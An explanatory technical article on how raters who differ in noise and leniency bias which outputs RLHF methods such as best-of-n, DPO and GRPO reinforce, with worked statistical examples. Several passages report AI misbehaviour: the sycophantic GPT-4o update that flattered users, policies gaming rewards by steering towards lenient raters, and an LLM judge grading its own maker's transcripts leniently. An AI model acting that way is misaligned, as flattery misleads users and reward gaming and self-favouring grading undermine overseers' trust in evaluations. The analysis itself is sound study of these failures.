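# How unequally reliable raters distort which outputs get reinforced

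## How ratings become rewards, and how raters differ

AI companies train language models partly on ratings. A rater, which can be a person or another language model (an LLM judge), scores an answer or picks the better of two, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Raters differ in how generous, consistent and accurate they are, and training can pass these differences on to the policy.

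Suppose two answers to the same question both deserve a 6 on a ten-point scale. One goes to a strict rater, who gives it a 5, and the other goes to a generous rater, who gives it an 8. The company trains only on answers that score at least 7, so it uses the second answer and discards the first. The policy then becomes slightly more likely to produce whatever distinguished the second answer, perhaps a longer introduction or a joke, although nobody judged that feature to be better. Over thousands of answers, the training data come to overrepresent those that happened to go to generous or erratic raters.

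### From a rating to a reward

By the time rating starts, the policy has already learned to continue text and to imitate good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, explain that developers also train on ratings because qualities such as tone, safety or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

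Ratings come as numerical scores, such as 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or as pairwise comparisons, where the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn comparisons into numbers, most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden value r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two values:

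P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When the values are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of one point in A's favour makes it 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every r changes none of the probabilities.

Raters can read only a small part of what a policy writes during training, so developers usually build a reward model to predict ratings for new prompts and answers. They take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.

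OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the loop. The policy generates responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This update can be done in several ways.

Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can show that output to the user with no further training, or can filter, which means fine-tuning the policy on the best output for each prompt or on every output that scores above a threshold, as in the example above.

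Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Each training example is a pair of answers, and the update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that this amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward.

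Policy-gradient training scores answers the policy has just generated and updates the policy according to each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below a baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one less likely. The best-known version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to help compute the baseline and limits the size of each update.

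Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, draws a group of answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. To get each answer's advantage, it subtracts this baseline from the answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, an answer with a reward of 8 has an advantage of +1.

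### A simple model of one rater

To work out what raters do to any of these methods, one needs a description of how a score comes about. The basic one is a straight line with some scatter:

s = a·q + b + noise

Here s is the score and q is the true quality, meaning the score an ideal rater would give under the stated instructions. Nobody observes q directly. The factor a is how far the rater's score moves when true quality moves by one point. The constant b is the rater's leniency, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The noise is a fresh random error in each rating that averages zero. Its standard deviation, σ, is large for a rater who would score the same answer quite differently on another day.

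It helps to count both q and s from the middle of the scale, so that 0 is an average answer and +2 is two points better than average. Then b measures leniency alone. The strict rater in the opening example had b = −1 and the generous one b = +2. Four imaginary raters show what each term does:

| Rater | a | b | σ | Average score, weak answer (q = −2) | Average score, strong answer (q = +2) | Chance of ranking two answers correctly when one is a point better |
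|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | +2 | 92% |
| Lenient | 1 | +2 | 0.5 | 0 | +4 | 92% |
| Erratic | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | +2 | 64% |
| Uses only the middle | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 71% |

The last column assumes that one rater scores both answers, with independent, normally distributed errors. The gap between the two scores then has a mean of a and a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance of a correct ranking depends only on a/σ. Leniency doesn't affect that ratio, so the lenient rater ranks answers exactly as well as the careful one and distorts the results only when their scores are pooled with other raters' scores.

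The erratic rater is right on average but wrong on more than a third of close calls. The rater who stays in the middle of the scale gives scores that hold less information, because the gaps between them are small and the noise is just as large. This rater is easy to mistake for a cautious one. Stretching the scores by a factor of 2.5 restores the gaps but enlarges the noise by the same factor.

For pairwise choices, the usual counterpart multiplies the Bradley–Terry gap by a rater-specific number, β. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. With a one-point gap, the rater has a 62% chance of picking the better answer at β = 0.5 and a 95% chance at β = 3. Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, which a single β per rater can't capture. A single σ per rater has the same limitation.

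### Three kinds of error

Averaging several raters' scores for the same output reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a single rating has noise σ, the average of k independent ratings has noise σ/√k, so four raters halve the noise. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on preferences across text and audio, found that audio ratings needed three or four raters per item to reach moderate reliability, and that good reliability required a ninefold increase in cost.

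A rater's constant leniency, b, shifts all their scores by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the answer looks like. Collecting more scores from the same rater doesn't remove this shift, but subtracting b does, if b can be estimated.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how much systematic shifts and random errors in ratings affect a reward model trained on them. It used HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings, and added systematic shifts in some runs and random label errors in others before training. The reward model averaged 0.843 on a standard benchmark when trained on clean ratings, between 0.808 and 0.846 in the shifted runs, and 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were randomly corrupted. The paper treats the shifts as nearly harmless and random error as the harder problem, but the worst shifted run lost almost as much as the run with 25% random corruption. These results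 come from one dataset and one base model.

Error can also depend on the output itself. A rater who gives extra credit for bullet points or confident jargon makes the same mistake every time those features appear. This content-dependent error is the most dangerous of the three under heavy training, because the policy can learn to add bullet points but cannot control which rater reads its answer. Adding more raters does not help if they all share the same preference.

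LLM judges and reward models can prefer different responses from the ones people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often models and people preferred responses that had been altered to add features such as structure, jargon or vagueness. For several of these features, the models chose the altered version more often than people did. Even for structure, where the reward models came closest to human judgement, the calibration error was about 15%.

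People also make errors that depend on the content, and some of these come and go. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's condition at the time of rating can push choices in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters working under the same conditions may all shift together. In the paper's example, a preference moves from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of only 0.12, which is trivial for one pair of answers but becomes a steady bonus for one style of answer when repeated over a whole class of prompts.

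### Who the raters are

Contract workers still do much of the rating. Anthropic engages them through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Thousands of people rate the output of Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic, according to reporting by The Guardian quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One of them had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

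More of the work now goes to specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project to improve Anthropic's Claude Code in which freelancers with software engineering backgrounds compare code from two unnamed models and choose the version they prefer, spending about an hour on each task. Mercor, a company that sells training data, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Many write detailed criteria for a good answer, and others score conversations against such criteria. Expertise does not guarantee good working conditions. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of this work, a former journalist says that Mercor offered her a rating job on a Sunday evening, with training to start 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep, so her σ was probably not the same at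 the end of the night as at the beginning.

Users also act as raters. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In OpenAI's assessment, the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour, and user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This error is content-dependent, so adding more raters to an already very large pool would not have averaged it out.

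LLM judges are the cheapest raters. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers using written principles, and its choices replace human ones. Liu and colleagues report that such feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at a much lower cost. But in tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, so its b depends on the stated author. Developers can do without raters where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, but such checks rarely cover tone or helpfulness.

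A dataset can also label ratings as human when a machine produced some of them. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A company that pays for five independent human opinions may therefore get the same chatbot's opinion more than once.

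Outsiders can check little of this. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly explained what form the ratings took, and gave only limited detail on how they selected and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

### When there is no single true quality

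All of this assumes that q exists, as it does when raters judge whether a program runs. But q may not exist when they judge whether a joke about religion is offensive, because two attentive raters with different values may give the same answer very different scores without either making a mistake.

Honest disagreement among raters affects even the measurement of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.77% in SHP. The SHP estimate probably counts a good deal of honest disagreement as noise, since labels with that much real error would be barely better than coin flips, and the paper reports more noise on ambiguous prompts.

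*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters might have. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Here q is whatever the designers would have said, and the designers can freely overrule a rater. In the second, raters supply evidence about either a fact or a community's beliefs. If the target is a community's beliefs, q is a spread of opinion, and a single number misrepresents it. In the third, raters have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. There is then no correct answer for them to miss, and high agreement between them is not a sign of quality.

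Because q is an ideal rater's score "under the stated instructions", how well it is defined depends on those instructions. A clear question, such as "does this answer follow the company's policy on medical advice?", defines q fairly well. If raters are only asked "which do you prefer?", q is poorly defined, and a b or σ estimated from their replies will mix a rater's carelessness with the rater's values. Designers therefore have to decide whether to treat disagreement as error before they try to weight raters. Coyne recommends that they split the rating task into separate dimensions and decide what role the raters have in each. Experts whose errors can be estimated might then rate factual accuracy, while a representative panel rates offensiveness and its disagreements stay in the data.

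## Why selecting high scores favours outputs from noisy or lenient raters

Even if the designers have settled what counts as quality and every rater is right on average, selecting the highest scores favours outputs scored by noisy raters. A high score can come from a good output or from an error that raised the score, and raters who make bigger errors are more likely to give high scores by mistake.

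### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described the optimizer's curse, which affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are unbiased and independent, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

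Choosing the highest of the three estimates introduces a bias, even though none is biased on its own, because an option is more likely to win when its error is positive. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to each of them, the one that most overestimates its value tends to win. Arbuzov (2026) recounts some classic figures in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of how errors pass through committees and contests. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

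The overestimate grows with the number of options. When all options are equally good, it averages 1.54 standard deviations of the error with ten options. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse shrinks when some options really are better than others. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated how fast it shrinks, after finding a simulation error that had made the curse look too mild. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. When the spacing is two standard deviations, the average shortfall is 0.21 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 92% of the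 time.

Outputs for a single prompt are probably closer to the bad end of this range. If one policy wrote all of them, they tend to be similar, so there is little true difference for scores to reflect. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which covers conversations with 21 language models, people's scores differed less between two answers from the same model than between answers from different models.

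If every score is equally noisy and no rater is lenient, the output with the highest score is still the best bet. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how companies choose between versions of a product after an experiment, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. In their simulations, picking the highest estimate was the best way to keep regret low whenever the options differed at all. Correcting for the winner's curse lowers the winner's estimate, but when all the estimates are equally noisy, it lowers them in the same proportion and so doesn't change their order. A developer should therefore still train on the highest-scoring output, but not trust its score as a measure of its quality.

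### When some raters are noisier than others

That reassurance fails when noise differs between raters. Take 10,000 outputs whose true quality q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Careful raters (σ = 0.5) score 9,000 of them, and erratic raters (σ = 2) score the other 1,000. No rater is lenient (a = 1 and b = 0 for everyone). Each output gets one score from a randomly assigned rater, so both groups see outputs that are equally good on average.

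A rater's scores vary because the outputs differ and because the rater makes errors. These two sources are independent, so their variances add:

- careful raters: 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, a standard deviation of 1.12
- erratic raters: 1 + 2² = 5, a standard deviation of 2.24

Both sets of scores have a mean of zero, but the erratic raters' scores have twice the standard deviation. If the developer keeps every output that scores above 2.5, the cut-off is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean for careful raters and 1.12 for erratic raters. About 1.27% of the careful raters' scores exceed it, compared with 13.2% of the erratic raters' scores. The developer keeps 114 outputs from the careful raters and 132 from the erratic ones, so the erratic raters supply 54% of the training set despite doing 10% of the rating.

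Their outputs are also much worse than the scores suggest. Of the variance in a rater's scores, only 1 part in 1 + σ² comes from true quality. When quality and errors are both normal, the best guess of an output's true quality is its score times that fraction:

expected q = s / (1 + σ²)

Expected quality is the score multiplied by 0.8 for careful raters and by 0.2 for erratic ones. A score of 3 therefore means an expected quality of 2.4 from a careful rater but 0.6 from an erratic one. An erratic rater would have to give a 12 to imply the same expected quality as a careful rater's 3. A rule that selects only on the score s treats the two 3s as equal, a mistake that corrected rules try to undo.

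The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a contest with the same ratios of noise to true spread. Fifteen of 30 imaginary charities had well-grounded estimates and 15 had speculative ones with errors four times as large, while the true effects came from the same distribution. Over 10,000 runs, the top speculative charity had a higher estimate than the top grounded one 93% of the time, and in most runs choosing it was a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. The erratic raters above score only a tenth of the outputs, rather than half, but most of the selected outputs are still ones they scored.

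Having an accurate rater can even reduce an output's chance of being selected. Arbuzov imagines ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An average output with a perfectly accurate rater has the same low chance of getting the top score when it competes with nine equally average outputs that have noisier raters.

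### The over-representation ratio

The over-representation ratio measures how far selection favours a rater. It is the rater's share of the selected outputs divided by their share of all rated outputs. For the erratic raters as a group, at a cut-off of 2.5, it is 54% / 10% = 5.4. Kirk and colleagues use a measure of the same form to show which groups of people bring up which topics more often than their numbers would suggest.

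A ratio of 1 means that selection neither favours nor disfavours the rater. The maximum is 1 divided by the rater's share of the work, which is 10 for the erratic raters here and 2 for someone who did half the rating. Comparing the percentages of their outputs that pass is therefore fairer when raters have very different workloads. In the example these are 13.2% and 1.27%, or about ten to one.

| Cut-off | Selected from careful raters (of 9,000) | Selected from erratic raters (of 1,000) | Erratic raters' share | Over-representation ratio | Average true quality of all selected outputs |
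|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 500 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 809 | 251 | 24% | 2.4 | 1.37 |
| 2.5 | 114 | 132 | 54% | 5.4 | 1.46 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 59 | 88% | 8.8 | 1.15 |

Raising the cut-off from 2.5 to 3.5 discards nearly three quarters of the selected outputs and leaves a worse set. But the average score of the selected outputs rises from 3.3 to 4.4, so a developer who looks only at the scores will believe the stricter filter worked.

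### Why stricter selection makes it worse

The shape of the normal distribution explains the pattern. For each score s, one can ask how many times as often an erratic rater gives it as a careful one does. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

0.5 · exp(0.3 · s²)

Near a score of 0, the ratio is 0.5, so erratic raters give middling scores half as often as the other raters because their scores are more spread out. The two kinds of rater are equally likely to give a score of about 1.5. The erratic rater gives a score of 2.5 3.3 times as often, and a score of 3.5 about 20 times as often. Because s is squared in the exponent, each further step up the scale increases the ratio by a larger factor than the last.

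In best-of-n, raising n has the same effect as raising the cut-off. If one of four outputs has an erratic rater and the other three have careful ones, the erratically rated output wins 35% of the time, 1.4 times its fair share of 25%. With one erratic rater among ten, that output wins 24% of the time, 2.4 times its fair share of 10%. If the same rater scores every output for a prompt, no output has this advantage, although an erratic rater will still often choose badly.

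Peer review shows how much strict selection can depend on noise. The NeurIPS conference twice sent a batch of papers to two separate committees. In 2014, by Arbuzov's account, the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted, and in 2021 the figure was 50.6%. The organisers of the 2021 experiment concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. Both experiments measured the combined noise of each committee and did not trace accepted papers to particular reviewers, lenient or otherwise.

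Real rating scales limit the effect because they have a top mark. On a ten-point scale, scores that would have gone higher are recorded as 10, so the strictest possible filter keeps only the 10s. If the top mark in the example covered everything above 2.5, the erratic raters' share would stop at 54%. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. As titotal points out, long-tailed errors, meaning occasional very large ones, make the curse stronger, while long-tailed differences in true value weaken it. A rater who is usually careful but occasionally misreads the scale and gives a terrible answer top marks could do more damage than that rater's σ suggests.

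### Loose filters and the bottom of the scale

When a developer keeps most of the outputs, those scored by noisy raters are less likely to be selected. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) applies the same model to hiring and admissions. Candidates from two groups are equally good and the estimates of their quality are unbiased, but one group's estimates are noisier. The group with the precise estimates gets less than its share when the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates, and the noisier group does when the selector takes more than half. In the rating example, a cut-off of −1 keeps 81% of the careful raters' outputs and 67% of the erratic raters'. The erratic raters' ratio falls to 0.84 because their large errors now mostly exclude outputs that deserved to stay.

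Noise can also produce a misleading improvement when a filter has a fixed cut-off. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if the number selected is fixed, making every error proportionally larger never improves the selected group. In the example, if careful raters had scored all 10,000 outputs and the developer had kept the best 246, the average true quality of those outputs would have been 2.10, compared with 1.46 for the 246 that passed the 2.5 cut-off. But if the cut-off is fixed and the number selected can vary, noise can raise the selected group's average quality. Lu and Smits show that, with independent normal errors, this happens only when an error-free filter would keep more than about 80% of the candidates.

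Suppose a filter should discard the worst tenth of outputs. With perfect ratings, the remaining outputs have an average quality of 0.20. If every rater has σ = 1, the same cut-off raises that average to 0.23, mainly because the filter now discards 18% of outputs instead of 10%. Many of the discarded outputs are fine, and some of the worst tenth still get through.

Erratic raters give most of the lowest scores for the same reason they give most of the highest. Both bell curves in the worked example are symmetrical, so erratic raters also give 54% of the scores below −2.5. This matters for any training method that also learns from rejected outputs. Small schools similarly tend to appear at both ends of school rankings, because their averages rest on fewer pupils and vary more by chance. Arbuzov cites an analysis of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 highest-scoring schools (12%) were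 among the smallest 3% of schools, four times their proportional share.

### Lenient raters, and raters who use the whole scale

If lenient raters who are as consistent as the careful ones (b = 1, σ = 0.5) replace the erratic raters, their scores have the same spread as the careful raters' scores but centre on 1. A cut-off of 2.5 is then only 1.34 standard deviations above their average, so 9.0% of the outputs they rate pass. These make up 44% of the selected outputs, a ratio of 4.4.

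Leniency does less harm than noise at a similar ratio, because lenient raters still rank outputs in nearly the right order. An output that a lenient rater scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6, compared with 0.6 for one that an erratic rater scores 3. The whole selected set averages 2.00 in true quality when the pool includes lenient raters and 1.46 when it includes erratic ones.

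The advantage of lenient raters also grows more slowly than that of erratic raters as selection becomes stricter. A lenient rater gives a score s exp((2s − 1)/2.5) times as often as a careful one, while the erratic rater's formula has s² in the exponent instead of s. In this example, lenient raters supply more of the selected outputs than erratic ones at any cut-off below 2. At exactly 2, each group supplies 36%, and above that erratic raters supply more.

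A rater can also give many of the top scores by stretching the scale. Someone with a = 2 and σ = 0.5 gives good outputs very high scores and bad ones very low scores. The table compares all three kinds of rater, assuming that each kind in turn scores 10% of the outputs and careful raters score the rest. For comparison, the outputs that careful raters score above 2.5 have an average true quality of 2.31.

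| Who scores the other 10% | Share of outputs above 2.5 | Share above 3.5 | Share below −2.5 | True quality of their outputs above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic (σ = 2) | 54% | 88% | 54% | 0.72 |
| Lenient (b = 1) | 44% | 62% | under 1% | 1.61 |
| Stretches the scale (a = 2) | 50% | 85% | 50% | 1.65 |

A high over-representation ratio therefore shows that selection favours a rater, but not why. Also counting the lowest scores identifies the lenient rater, who almost never gives them. These counts cannot distinguish the erratic rater from the one who stretches the scale, even though the latter's selected outputs are more than twice as good. Telling those two raters apart requires having the same outputs rated again.

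### How large the effect is in real ratings

The effect would be simple to measure directly with a dataset that records who gave each score, by counting how many of the top-scored outputs each rater scored. There seems to be no published count of this kind for the preference data that developers use to train language models, so the size of the effect in practice has to be inferred from how much raters differ.

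*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the necessary figures, although its raters judged paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, each scored 50 works from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. If both of these experts split their extremes evenly between 1s and 5s, a developer who kept only the 5s would take about eight times as many works from the second as from the first. These were trained specialists with a detailed scoring guide and reference paintings to consult throughout, so ordinary rating pools may well vary more. The figures can't show whether the expert with 81% extreme scores was erratic or simply used the ends of the scale.

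For language models, PRISM is more informative. Nearly 1,400 people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which raters didn't see, along with a code for the person who gave it. The scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100, so some people use the slider almost like a three-point scale. In 40 cases where different people rated the same response, their scores were 35.4 points apart on average. If the errors were normally distributed and equally large for everyone, that would mean a standard deviation of about 31 points per rating. But this figure mixes leniency and noise with honest disagreement, and PRISM asked many participants to raise controversial subjects.

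People also differ in how consistently they rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Most people were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied a good deal, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Real pools therefore don't divide into careful and erratic raters as the worked example does. Removing the few most erratic raters would still leave a range of σ, and a strict score cut-off would favour outputs rated by the noisier people who remained.

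A single threshold can also cause errors when a pipeline mixes text with audio. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found smaller gaps between people's scores for audio, so a threshold set on text could turn real audio preferences into ties or even reverse them. The paper recommends setting thresholds separately for each format.

Upward errors collect at the top of real datasets. Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, sorted UltraFeedback, a public set of model answers scored by an LLM judge, from highest rating to lowest. Some answers rated 10 had highly negative written critiques. The team reported a bug and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Although the cause was a scoring bug rather than an erratic rater, a developer who trained on the answers rated 10 would have been worst affected, as expected when selecting for high scores.

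The amount of distortion in a particular pipeline depends heavily on how noisy its worst raters are. In the worked example, lowering the erratic raters' σ from 2 to 1 cuts their share of the outputs scoring above 2.5 from 54% to 25%, and their share above 3.5 from 88% to 46%. To know which figures are closer to their own pipeline, a developer needs the spread of true quality and each rater's σ, separated from leniency and scale use. Neither the painting scores nor the PRISM comparisons provide all of these.

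## Which training methods pass rater error on to the model

The training method determines how much of this distortion reaches the policy. Best-of-n, filtering and some forms of DPO train only on outputs with extreme scores, and erratic and lenient raters give a disproportionate share of those scores. Policy-gradient methods train on every output, so random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but errors from leniency may not.

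### Methods that keep only the extremes

Best-of-n and filtering pass on the whole effect described so far, because the policy imitates the outputs that scored highest. DPO also learns from rejected outputs, so it can pick up rating errors at both ends of the scale.

Developers who use DPO often generate several answers to a prompt, score them, and pair the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this method and cites earlier work in which five answers per prompt were enough for large gains. Suppose an erratic rater (σ = 2) scores one of the five and careful raters (σ = 0.5) score the other four, with true quality spread as in the earlier worked example. The erratic rater's answer gets the highest score 31% of the time and the lowest score equally often, so it appears in 63% of the pairs, compared with 40% if all the raters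 were equally noisy. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair with a mistaken top score counts as much as any other.

The pair can also come from nearer the middle of the reward range. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picked seven answers per prompt, including those with the minimum and maximum rewards and those closest to one and two standard deviations from the mean, and trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. In the worked example, an erratic rater is 3.5 times as likely as a careful one to give a score two standard deviations above the pool's mean, but only 0.8 times as likely to give a score one standard deviation above it. Choosing pairs from nearer the middle would therefore remove the erratic raters' advantage, but the answers in each pair would also differ less in true quality, so more pairs would be in the wrong order.

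If one rater scores every answer to a prompt, that rater's leniency can't change the order of the answers. But if a filter uses the same cut-off for all prompts, more answers will pass for prompts scored by a lenient rater.

### Random noise in policy-gradient training

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, generates an answer, works out which change to the model's parameters would make that answer more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. An error in the rating therefore makes the step too large or too small, but if the errors average zero, the expected step is correct.

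Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for noise that averages zero and does not depend on the answer. The noise makes each update less precise, adding variance of at most a constant times σ²/K, where σ² is the average noise variance and K is the number of answers behind the update. Replacing a tenth of the careful raters with erratic ones raises σ² from 0.25 to 0.625, so a developer would need about 2.5 times as many answers to keep the added variance the same. In the filtering example, the same erratic raters supplied 54% of the training set.

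The result also changes how to spend a rating budget. Getting four ratings per answer instead of one costs four times as much and cuts the noise variance to a quarter. For the same cost, rating four times as many answers once each reduces the noise in the update by the same amount, and also reduces the randomness that comes from sampling few answers. When generating answers is cheap, it is therefore better in plain policy-gradient training to rate more answers than to rate each one repeatedly. Best-of-n is different because a single large rating error can decide which answer wins.

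Developers rarely use plain REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO limit the size of updates, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With either of these steps, an average rater error of zero no longer guarantees a correct average update.

### When the policy is paid for reaching a lenient rater

Leniency doesn't average zero, so its effect depends on which answers go to which raters. With a = 1 for every rater, the expected reward of an output y is

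expected reward of y = q(y) + Σ P(r | y) · b_r

The sum runs over all raters r. P(r | y) is the chance that rater r scores output y, and b_r is that rater's leniency. The second term is a bonus unrelated to quality.

If the company assigns raters at random, the average bonus b from lenient raters is the same for every output, so leniency adds noise but doesn't change which outputs the policy learns to prefer. When a tenth of the raters have b = 1 and the rest have b = 0, leniency adds 0.09 to the noise variance.

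Suppose the company has a lenient team with b = 1 and another team with b = 0. It sends 80% of Spanish answers to the lenient team, but 10% of English ones. When a user mixes the two languages, the policy can answer in either. A Spanish answer has an expected bonus of 0.8 and an English one 0.1, so the policy gains 0.7 points by answering in Spanish, whatever the user would have preferred. Timor and colleagues show that this kind of bias adds its own direction to the expected update, and that averaging more samples does not remove it.

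Rater leniency biases the expected policy-gradient update only if the answer affects which rater scores it. If raters are chosen from the prompt alone, all answers to a prompt have the same expected bonus from leniency, and the bonus cancels out of the expected update. Companies can easily break this condition, for example by sending answers with code to programmers or long answers to full-time staff. In a long conversation, the policy can also steer towards topics that lenient raters handle.

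A reward model can create the same problem even when the answer has no influence on who rates it. If lenient raters scored most of the medical examples and the reward model learned from their raw scores, it may have learned to give medical language a higher reward. The policy can then earn that reward by adding medical language to other answers. Training the reward model on pairwise comparisons avoids this error if the same rater judged both answers, because the rater's leniency, b, cancels.

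### How GRPO can magnify a small difference in leniency

Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to one prompt. A strict judge scores seven of them and gives each the same score, s. A lenient judge scores the eighth and gives it s + d. GRPO calculates the eighth answer's advantage as follows:

- The group's mean is s + d/8, so the eighth answer is 7d/8 above it.
- The group's standard deviation is √7 · d/8.
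- The advantage is 7d/8 divided by √7 · d/8, which is √7, or about 2.65.

The gap d cancels, so a tenth of a point of leniency has the same effect as five points. Each of the other seven answers gets an advantage of −0.38. No answer in a group of eight can have an advantage above √7, and a single correct answer among seven wrong ones gets exactly that. The policy therefore receives as strong a push towards the lenient judge's answer as it would towards the only correct solution to a maths problem. (Some implementations use a slightly larger version of the standard deviation, which lowers the figure to 2.47.)

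If the lenient judge grades a randomly chosen answer each time, these pushes have no consistent direction and create a lot of noise, but they add up if the judge tends to get a certain kind of answer.

The gap stops mattering only when the other scores tie exactly, which can easily happen when judges give whole-number scores. If both judges' scores also have random noise of σ = 0.5, the lenient judge's answer gets an average advantage of about 2.2 when d = 2 and a little under 1 when d = 0.5.

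*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same magnification in a system that recommends lists of items, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. When only one of the eight lists in a group had a hit, its advantage was the same whether one person in 40 or all 40 had named the item. One model's training diverged under this scaling, while another model, with a control on list length, trained well. The paper therefore treats the magnification as a worst case.

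Variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the lenient judge's answer gets an advantage of 7d/8, which is small when the difference in leniency, d, is small. DAPO drops groups in which every answer has the same reward. It would have dropped this group if the strict judge had scored all eight answers, but it keeps the group because the lenient judge's score differs from the others.

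### One judge for the whole group

Sending all eight answers to one judge removes the leniency problem, because the judge's leniency, b, raises every score and the mean by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in how much of the scale judges use. But this division doesn't remove noise, and it hides how noisy each judge is.

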